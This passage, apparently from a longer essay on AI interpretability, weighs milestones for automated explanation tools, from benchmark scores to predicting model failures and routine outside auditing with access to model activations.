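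Agents will probably match the experts' score first, since scores on that benchmark rise with general ability, but this would be weak evidence that their explanations are right. Predicting a failure in a commercial model would be much stronger evidence, and researchers have already done this in a small sparse model. Routine outside use is the only milestone here that matches the definition of a mature tool. It may also take the longest, because developers would have to give auditors access to their models' activations and the tool would have to keep working when the model changes.
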